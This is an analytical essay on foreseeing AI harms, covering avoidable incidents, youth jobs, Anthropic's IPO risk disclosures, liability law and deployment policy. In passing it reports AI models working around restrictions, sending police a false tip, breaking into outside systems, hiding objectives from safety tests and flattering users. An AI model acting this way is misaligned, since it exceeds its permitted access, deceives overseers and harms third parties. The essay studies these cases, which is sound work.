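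Anthropic's review found other unintended actions, including exploiting basic coding flaws and getting around fees. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Saachi Jain described a similar problem at OpenAI the same year, so both companies should expect it in their next models. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off internet access for all internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such actions.

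The most serious incident of the year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, and it later conceded that some of them could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Which surprises were avoidable

The three explanations of a surprise (unforeseeable, not looked for, or foreseen but not acted on) apply to these cases as follows:

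| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: misuse | **No surprise to classify** | OpenAI foresaw misuse and acted, but had found none after nine months |
| GPT-3: medical spam | **Foreseen, with too little done** | Spam was on the 2019 list, but OpenAI's first safeguards concentrated on other misuse |
| GPT-3: racist role-play | **Foreseeable, but nobody looked hard enough** | A small trial with few restrictions would probably have revealed it |
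| ChatGPT: number of users | **Foreseeable in outline; the number perhaps unforeseeable** | A trial could have measured how much people liked it, but not how fast they would tell each other |
| GPT-4o: flattery | **Foreseen, but not acted on** | Staff had discussed the risk, and testers felt uneasy before release |
| GPT-5 models: goblins | **Foreseeable, but nobody looked; later seen and left alone** | Comparing word counts would probably have shown the habit, and OpenAI knew of it in November |
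| Claude: false police tip | **Foreseeable, but nobody looked** | Anthropic's instructions did not cover a very common feature of websites |
| OpenAI's agents: Hugging Face | **Foreseen, but not acted on** | OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier |

Only the speed of ChatGPT's growth was arguably unforeseeable. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set priorities for AI safety research. They similarly concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

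These verdicts are probably too harsh on the companies. A company can clearly explain a fault only after finding its cause, and a fault with a known cause nearly always looks avoidable. Companies are less likely to write about faults that nobody can explain. And although each missing test would have taken little time or money, the companies had thousands of others to choose from.

This objection applies less to the verdicts on GPT-4o and Hugging Face, because staff could see the relevant signs before the harm. But nobody outside the companies knows how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. Testers' unease gave OpenAI good reason to wait if it is rare, but it is a poor warning if they feel it before every release.

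### Young people's jobs

In all these cases people agree about what happened, but they often disagree about effects that are spread thinly across society. In 2022 OpenAI thought its models' effects on the labour market might already be significant, but admitted that it did not understand the net effect well. Four years later, studies from three countries still differ on whether AI has reduced youth employment.

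In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations where AI could do the most work was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed occupations. In 2025, the same Stanford researchers had found a relative decline of 13%, using records from the payroll company ADP.

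*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but with no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

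The French findings on hiring and employment can both be right. Suppose 1,000 young people work in an exposed occupation, 30% of them leave each year, and employers normally hire 300 to replace them. If hiring falls by 10%, to 270, the occupation still has 970 young workers after a year, a 3% drop that is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. If nothing else changes, the number will eventually settle at 900, so someone who looks only at employment may notice the effect years late.

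A gap between two groups also doesn't show how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and then 100 who would have worked in exposed jobs take other jobs instead. The groups now have 900 and 1,100 workers, a gap of 18%, although just as many young people are working. Those 100 may have worse jobs, which would be a harm, but a different one from unemployment. The American figure could reflect lost jobs, this kind of movement, or both.

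The Canadian comparison could be misleading in the opposite direction, because AI could also reduce the hiring of young people in jobs it can't do. If graduates who can't get office jobs apply for work in shops, they may take places that other young people would have had. If hiring then fell equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, the cause would seem to be something other than AI, such as a weak economy.

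The timing doesn't settle the matter either. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when many central banks were raising interest rates and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Employers may also have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not it could, which would make the drop in hiring partly an effect of their forecast.

The Singapore priorities describe diffuse effects like these as hard to study. For effects on mental health, they recommend real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as in medicine. Researchers could have studied effects on jobs in a similar way if OpenAI had released ChatGPT in some regions, chosen at random, a year before others. Employers in different regions compete with each other, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but much better than the ones available now. Over a billion people now use AI, so researchers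 can no longer run that trial for chatbots in general, though they could still run one for a new kind of agent.

### What a company's own account can establish

Nearly everything known about GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins comes from OpenAI, and most of what is known about the false tip comes from Anthropic. Only the companies could have described the reward signals, the test results or the order in which staff noticed things. Their accounts are most believable where they are embarrassing, since OpenAI, for example, had little to gain from inventing testers who felt uneasy and were overruled.

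Companies' accounts of these problems are less reliable about causes, unless the company ran an experiment. OpenAI has good evidence about what caused the goblins, because it compared answers with and without the Nerdy personality and checked which ones received higher rewards. For GPT-4o, it gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part. To establish whether each one did, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and publish the results.

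OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That was true, but the post left out the most important fact, the testers' warning. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough. Someone who read only the first post would have concluded that OpenAI had no warning and put the case in the wrong row of the table.

Companies often leave out totals. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, but did not say how many it had investigated or how many fell into each category of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how wrong its expectations were. Motives are even harder to check. OpenAI says it released the GPT-4o update because users liked it, and that may be the whole reason. But staff who felt pressure from a rival's next release might not have written that pressure down, or even recognised it.

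Companies also judge how serious their own incidents were. Anthropic said the actions it disclosed in October had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that the tip had done little damage, but objected that the model had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder. They could confirm part of Anthropic's account because the tip was in their own records. Outsiders can check more when a company publishes its evidence. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic released a transcript of its model's actions so that other researchers could build on its analysis.

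A company can't report incidents it hasn't detected, but outsiders can help estimate how many it missed, using a method similar to the one ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its records and assessors, searching separately, find 30, including 10 that the company also found. The company found a third of the assessors' incidents, so if it also found a third of all incidents, there were 120 in total. Together, the two searches found 60 different incidents and missed the other 60. This estimate assumes that every incident is equally easy to find. If both searches mostly found the obvious ones, the number missed would be higher.

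## What companies say under legal and financial liability

A company has less freedom to leave things out when it first sells shares to the public than when it publishes its own account of an incident. In the United States, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, and describe the material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. If it omits one and investors lose money as a result, they can sue without proving that the company was careless. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they show that they investigated properly.

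Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The website The State of AI had already written that existential risk, such as human extinction, had been "an unusually cheap thing" for the company to discuss. Now a misleading statement on the subject could cost Anthropic money in court.

### Why a long list says little about probability

Lawyers draft these lists to protect companies from "the liabilities of inadequate disclosure" (McIntyre, 2012, *Facebook Lists Its Greatest Risk Factors*). A company can lose a lawsuit for omitting a risk, but hardly ever for listing one that never happened, so its lawyers tend to add anything plausible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a professor who studies IPOs, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

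Anthropic's list of risks for investors is long. It fills 93 of 335 pages, while that of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, fills 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's list, compared with 15,600 in that of Facebook, now called Meta. The second-longest list in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. It is more than three times as long as Facebook's, but few people think quantum computers are three times as dangerous as Facebook, so length is a poor measure of danger.

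A listed risk may also be very unlikely. US courts weigh an event's probability against its size when they decide whether it is material. A 0.1% chance of losing a company's entire value and a 10% chance of losing 1% of it both have an expected cost of 0.1% of that value. A lawyer might well list both risks and use "could" to describe each.

Extinction is an odd item on such a list, because no lawsuits could follow it. Anthropic's lawyers presumably also had milder outcomes in mind. Ortutay quotes a warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses".

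A prospectus's statements about the past are better evidence, because a company can be penalized for describing something as a mere possibility when it knows it has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that, for more than two years, it had described misuse of its users' data as only a risk when it knew the data had been misused. Careful lawyers therefore change "may happen" to "has happened" once an event occurs.

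### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes failures that have already happened as well as possible ones. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that attempts to get around them have succeeded. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance has already fallen short once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors it could lose sight of parts of its own operations.

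| Subject | What Anthropic says has happened | What it says could happen | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its best models have shown abilities that could help people develop them | Safeguards could fail to stop such misuse | ABC News |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Nolan |
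| Its own operations | Models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research | Misaligned models could undermine that work or the training of later models | Nolan |
| Human oversight | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | Models could work faster than human reviewers can check | Mills |
| Computing power | It underestimated how much it would need | It could end up paying for more than it uses | Mills |
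| Insurance | Its policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement | A catastrophe could exceed what the whole industry can cover | Sellers and Nolan |

The second and third rows matter most for foresight because in them Anthropic predicts that its own predictions could get worse. A model that hides its objectives well gets the same test results as a model with nothing to hide. If the model hiding its objectives then helps write the tests for its successor, the developer may not notice anything wrong with either. OpenAI's goblins also passed from one model to the next, even though they were easy to see.

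The row on computing power concerns money rather than safety, but it is still informative. Anthropic had good data on its own computing needs and strong reason to forecast them correctly, yet it underestimated them. It has since committed to spending about $750 billion on computing.

The prospectus is least informative about probability. Anthropic introduces existential risk with the words "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and gives no number in that passage. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to The State of AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger considerably.

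That criticism seems right. An investor who read only that passage could not tell whether Anthropic's leaders thought the chance was one in ten or one in ten thousand. The company may have had an ordinary reason for the wording, since the law doesn't require a number and future plaintiffs could attack one. But this means the boldest forecasts appear in interviews and posts, where being wrong has few consequences.

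### How Facebook's warnings compare with what happened

Enough time has passed to check the warnings in Facebook's IPO prospectus against later events. In the version it filed with the SEC in April 2012, when it had 901 million monthly users, Facebook warned that outside developers might store users' information and then fail to protect it or break Facebook's rules. Six years later the public learned that a research firm, Cambridge Analytica, had bought data on as many as 87 million users from a developer, Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected it through a personality quiz. Salinas and Newberg compare the warning with the scandal in *Facebook predicted exactly what's happening right now in its IPO filing*.

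The warning was too general to count as predicting exactly what happened, since almost any company that shares data with developers could have written it. Only about 300,000 people had installed Kogan's quiz, but it also collected data on their friends, nearly 300 for each person who took it. The US Federal Trade Commission had already given a better warning about this route in 2011. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* described how users who restricted information to "Friends Only" were still sharing it with the apps their friends used.

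Facebook knew about this because it had settled the FTC's case. The law firm Mintz (2012) noted that the prospectus covers the settlement extensively. The privacy association IAPP (2012) counted 35 mentions of privacy in it and quoted the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who was struck by "how aware they are of the vulnerabilities". Facebook foresaw the harm, but it limited what apps could learn about a user's friends only after Kogan had the data.

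Facebook did much worse at warning of harms to society in its 2012 prospectus. The fifteen pages on its users, products and legal exposure don't mention elections, misinformation, incitement or mental health. In 2016, Russian operatives used fake Facebook accounts to influence American voters. In 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2021, a former employee leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook had agreed to buy in the month it filed the prospectus, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. People still argue about how much harm Facebook caused in each case.

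Several factors behind these harms do appear there, but as threats to Facebook. It estimated that 5–6% of its accounts, or over 40 million, were false or duplicates. It worried that advertisers might doubt its user numbers and that hostile users would damage its brand. It listed "political, social, or economic instability" as a danger of doing business abroad, but did not consider whether its own product might add to it. Its lawyers had the right facts but were considering only how Facebook's shareholders might lose money.

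### Costs to everyone else

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes the same criticism of Anthropic, whose prospectus mentions job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam and compared it with the prospectus. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow when people leave their work to a machine.

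Some of the register's examples are unfair to Anthropic. A Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged innocent people has little to do with frontier AI. An omission from the prospectus also doesn't prove that nobody at the company thought of the harm, since Amodei's essay covers several harms that matter little to investors. But Chakravorti is right that a prospectus is the wrong place to look for a company's full view of the consequences. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The proposal has a precedent, because Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

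### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers lose business when they refuse risks they could have priced, and lose money when they price risks too low. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Yet in 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover against chatbots that perform worse than expected, for example if the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Anyone can measure that share by testing the chatbot on many questions, so underperformance of this kind is a measurable risk in Knight's sense.

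An insurer may refuse a risk that it understands well, so the exclusions don't prove that insurers can't foresee what AI will do. Suppose an insurer knows that 10,000 businesses each have exactly a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If all the businesses use the same model, and one fault would hit all of them at once, the expected cost is still $100 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which it might be unable to afford.

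EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that insurers may lack either the capacity or the expertise to cover a catastrophe. Only a lack of expertise is a failure of foresight. Carpenter and colleagues' method of pricing invented catastrophes might give insurers some of that expertise, but not the money to cover the losses.

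Anthropic can still buy insurance, but its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Sellers adds that insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive, and that the company has promised to compensate others with no upper limit. So insurers seem fairly confident about small, measurable failures and much less confident about large ones, but we can't tell from their behaviour how much of this is because they can't predict large failures and how much is because the payouts would be so large.

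### What a reasonable person would have foreseen

Injured members of the public usually have to rely on negligence law, under which people are generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Judges developed this rule case by case. Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the rule requires people to think through the likely effects of their actions, including how others will react, but does not hold them liable for consequences they could not have expected.

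This standard is different from asking whether anyone at all could have known, and its result can depend on who is suing. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and sparks from welding at a wharf led to a fire. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London, held that the ship's operators were not liable to the wharf's owners, because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Five years later it held the operators liable to the owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire, because a competent engineer would have seen a small risk. The wharf's owners had not tried to prove that the fire was foreseeable, since that would have made their own welders look careless.

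Rane argues that the usual standard works badly for AI. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology, a culture and many experiences. They apply the same instincts to a language model because it imitates human conversation, but its mistakes can be quite unlike a person's, so a user can't be expected to foresee them. The paradox in her title is that the developer could foresee them, with enough time and testing, but has little incentive to look because what it finds may help someone sue it.

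Companies often respond that the user should have prevented the harm. Rane cites a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury partly accepted this argument, putting two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, although Rane says the jury was not convinced.

She proposes a set of presumptions that stand unless a company rebuts them. Regulators would presume that people will mistakenly credit AI with human qualities, and that developers need incentives to test their systems and share the results. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than people, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming someone. To rebut a presumption, a company could publish full analyses of its model's behaviour, with data and code that others can check. It could also show that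 independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses, and that the company reviews any new use of a model it has already vetted.

This would make companies pay for their ignorance, as intended. But no company could fully meet the condition about actual uses at launch, because nobody has used the system yet. The presumption against using AI in decisions that could cause harm also looks too broad, because it would cover much of medicine and driving, where people make fatal mistakes too.

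### Whether it pays not to know

American courts have held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field since at least an asbestos case in 1973, and expect them to test their products, so ignorance is in principle a poor defence. But a plaintiff still has to prove what a test would have found, which is hard if the company never ran it.

Liability can make it cheaper for a company not to test its product, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new product has a fault that would do the public $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost $30 million. A company that finds the fault will fix it, because it would almost certainly lose in court if it knew and did nothing. If it never tests, its victims have only a 25% chance of proving that it should have tested.

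| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and fix any fault | $1m + 20% × $30m = **$7m** | **$7m** |
| Don't test | 20% × 25% × $100m = **$5m** | 20% × $100m = **$20m** |

The company saves $2 million by not testing, but this costs everyone combined an extra $13 million. If the victims' chance of winning were above 35%, testing would be cheaper for the company too. So whether a company faces more liability from knowing or from not knowing depends largely on how easily outsiders can prove that it failed to test.

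AI companies seem to feel this pressure. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Some disclosure rules could make it worse. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any "rogue AI" incidents they knew of. Anthropic seems to have found its false police tip by going back through its logs, and a company that never searched its logs would have had much less to disclose.

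But Rane's claim about incentives can't fully explain what companies do, because Anthropic did search its logs, and both it and OpenAI publish a great deal that plaintiffs could use against them. They may want to reassure customers, keep staff or avoid harsher laws, and some of their employees care about safety for its own sake. A company can also study a harm and still not acknowledge it. Makers of leaded petrol left some of its harms unexamined, but Exxon studied the climate carefully and then cast doubt on the results.

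### Three laws that mention foresight

Foreseeability appears in different forms in newer laws such as the European Union's AI Act, its revised product liability directive, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53.

| Law | Key words | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended uses that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or contact with other systems | Misuse that a provider could not reasonably expect |
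| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | Harm spread over many small incidents |
| EU product liability directive | A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered" | Defects that no existing knowledge could reveal |

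The directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, comes closest to the strict meaning of "unforeseeable". To use the defence, a manufacturer has to show that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. It isn't enough that the manufacturer did not know, or even that a typical company would not have known, so failing to test doesn't help. Knowledge that emerges while the product is still under the manufacturer's control also counts, so a company that hosts a model can't rely only on the scientific knowledge available at launch. DuPont would have had the same difficulty with the CFCs it went on selling after 1974.

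SB 53 is narrower than the AI Act. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of a million people one at a time would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53's definition, even if the harm was easy to foresee. Under the AI Act, people forming attachments to a work assistant could count as foreseeable human behaviour. The Act's test is what a provider could reasonably expect, so published research on a new kind of misuse makes it harder for companies to say they could not have expected it.

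### Liability whatever anyone foresaw

Investors who lose money because of an omission in a company's prospectus don't have to prove that the company was careless, but people harmed by its product often do. Supporters of strict liability want to remove that burden for people harmed by AI, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it, regardless of intention or negligence. Kahn compares this to owning a tiger, since in many places the owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. He connects the idea's growing support to the "rogue AI" incidents of 2026 and to the companies' own increasingly urgent warnings.

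Under strict liability, the company with the invented product has to pay for all $100 million of harm. Not testing then costs it an expected $20 million instead of $5 million, so it will spend the $7 million on testing. Courts don't have to work out what the company knew, or what it would have found if it had looked. Strict liability can't make anyone foresee an unforeseeable harm, but it does move the cost from the victims to the company that profited.

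Kahn also notes three objections: that strict liability might not work, that it could curtail open-source AI, and that it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first is serious for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would cover about 13% of a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage, and insurers might not cover the rest. Once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, liability gives it no further reason to prevent a worse catastrophe.

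Open-source developers earn little or nothing from most users and can't recall a model once people have copied it, but they might have to pay for whatever a stranger does with it. A developer that must pay for harm done through a customer's product may prefer to sell that product itself and control how people use it. Making only the developer pay would also give its customers less reason to test, yet in the letting agent's case only the software firm knew that its tool would read applicants' letters and could send email.

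Strict liability also requires victims to prove that the product caused their harm. A patient who received the wrong dose may be able to do that. A lonely chatbot user or a graduate who can't find work probably can't, because researchers disagree about whether AI causes loneliness or graduate unemployment. Companies would then have a much stronger reason to investigate harms that a court could trace to them, but little added reason to investigate other harms.

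## Deciding when consequences cannot be foreseen

Even a company with strong incentives to look for harms has to approve some releases without knowing their consequences, and so do the governments that regulate it. Technology policy researchers have argued for decades about how to make such decisions.

### Collingridge's argument

David Collingridge gave the best-known analysis in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma named after him rests on three premises:

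1. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and are able to change the technology.
2. While a technology is new, they can change it, but they can't know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. Once the effects are apparent, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

If all three are true, people will rarely have both the knowledge and the power to act. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, other industries and people's daily lives depended on the car.

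Like Popper, Collingridge thought mistakes were unavoidable, and he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He therefore advised people to choose options that are "corrigible", or easy to correct. An option is corrigible if people would notice a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake would do little damage in the meantime, and correcting it would cost little. When people can't estimate the cost of correction, he advised them to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they would lose less by abandoning them.

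*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists four signs Collingridge identified that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power and the space shuttle. Frontier AI is a mixed case. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old GPT-4o after an update made it flatter users, but data centres show all four signs, and Anthropic alone has committed about $750 billion to computing. A company with commitments that large can withdraw one model much more easily than it can decide that people should use AI less.

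Croy mainly objects that corrigibility costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, since they had neither the idea nor the instruments. The mistakes that corrigibility would let developers fix might also turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a faster but less flexible approach may be better. Croy also doubts that people are always either unable to predict a technology's effects or too late to control them. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. He therefore recommends only that developers include some corrigible options among those they pursue.

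This objection defeats the rule "always choose the most corrigible option", but people can often judge roughly how bad a mistake might be without knowing what it will be. They can also learn from similar technologies. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* points out that pornography, gambling and loan sharking have tended to be the first to exploit new technologies. A developer could use that pattern to prepare for misuse of a product that nobody has used yet.

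Genus and Stirling's own criticisms are more political. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but he did not explain how to identify them or give them influence over powerful companies and governments. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly. Their point about who has a say matters for AI because a decision that is easy for a company to reverse may have effects that other people cannot easily undo. A company can withdraw a model in a day, but withdrawing it won't bring back the clients a translator lost while it was available.

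### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes a long time to collect. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that bad rules do too. For example, a law requiring a particular safety test might still be in force long after models had learned to recognise the test.

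In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer did not settle the question either. The companies could remove the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary, so this was the kind of corrigible decision Collingridge recommended.

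Governments that demand strong evidence before making any rules may never get it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies control much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

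Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They criticise a group of seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, who had called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. But the two positions are largely compatible. A government could rely on fairly weak evidence to require companies to report incidents, since such a rule costs little and is easy to repeal, and still demand much stronger evidence before banning a kind of model.

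### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment depends on how AI progresses. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which case the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, while society adapts in small steps. It used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. If that were true, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from today's weak ones, and could only practise by treating the weak ones with great caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

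The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023) that nobody would accept this reasoning from a drug company. Before a company can sell a drug, it has to show that the drug is safe and effective through controlled trials with volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi adds that repeatedly releasing a product with known problems does not in itself fix them.

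One reply is that drug companies also keep studying approved drugs in larger populations and over longer periods, as Mizrahi mentions. Another is that a drug has a stated purpose and a defined group of patients, while people can use a chatbot for almost anything, so no trial could cover all its uses. Both are good reasons to keep learning after release, but they don't justify skipping the earlier stages. ChatGPT reached a million people in five days, far more than take part in a typical drug trial. A regulator also decides whether the evidence for a drug is good enough, whereas in iterative deployment the company usually decides for itself.

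Consent is harder still, because AI affects people who never chose to use it. During a test, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, though the police had not agreed to take part.

OpenAI's reasoning also weakens as progress speeds up. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most lessons will carry over, but in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It says that if the risks of a future model became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools and technologies the model had developed.

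### What a trial stage is worth

An invented example shows when a gradual release helps. Suppose that releasing a model gains 100 if the model is harmless and loses 400 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 20%. The expected value of a full release is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

so the company has no reason to prefer releasing the model to keeping it back.

Now suppose the company first releases the model to a small group. If harm shows up during this trial, the company withdraws the model and loses only 10. Let d be the probability that a harmful model reveals itself in time. If it doesn't, the company goes ahead with the full release and loses 400. The expected value is then

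0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × [10d + 400 × (1 − d)] = 78d

A trial that always reveals harm in time is therefore worth 78, one that reveals it half the time is worth 39, and one that never does is worth nothing.

In practice nobody would know that the chance of harm was 20%. A good trial makes that number matter less. If the chance of harm is p, the expected value is 100 − 500p + 390pd, which gives these results:

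| Probability that harm shows in time (d) | Expected value if the chance of harm is 20% | Highest chance of harm at which releasing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 39 | 33% |
| 90% | 70 | 67% |
| 100% | 78 | 91% |

This partly answers Croy. A company that is confident its trial would reveal harm can go ahead without knowing whether the chance of harm is 10% or 50%. But it still has to judge how likely the trial is to reveal harm, and how bad an undetected harm would be.

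Trials also delay deployment. If the delay eliminated a tenth of the benefits of a harmless model, the expected value would fall by 8, and the trial would be worth running only if d were above about 10%.

The size of the possible loss matters much more. If a harmful release would cause a loss of 40,000 instead of 400, a trial that caught 90% of harmful models would still leave an expected loss of about 720. The trial would have to catch more than 99% of them before releasing the model made sense.

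### Precaution and pauses

People who expect losses on that scale usually favour the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of the principle forbid a new technology until its developers prove that it is safe.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the case for precaution with frontier AI. It is part of a series in which people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views. The paper reviews five AI companies' plans for managing severe risks, as published up to March 2025. It compares the companies to people crossing a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines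 they can't yet detect. It finds that the companies did best at avoiding known dangers and had almost no plan for dangers they had not identified.

Collman and colleagues found that companies often assumed that if they had dealt with every danger they knew of, they had dealt with every important one. Anthropic, for example, left the danger of highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not understand that danger well enough, yet it also promised to make a compelling case that no danger it left out was substantial. Companies also treated a test that found no dangerous ability as evidence that the model had none.

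Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including risks nobody has identified, and to stop if that risk exceeds the benefits. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. The policy it adopted in February 2026 requires it to report overall assessments of risk as well as which thresholds a model has crossed. But its report on Claude Mythos Preview uses phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which investors, regulators and rivals could each read differently.

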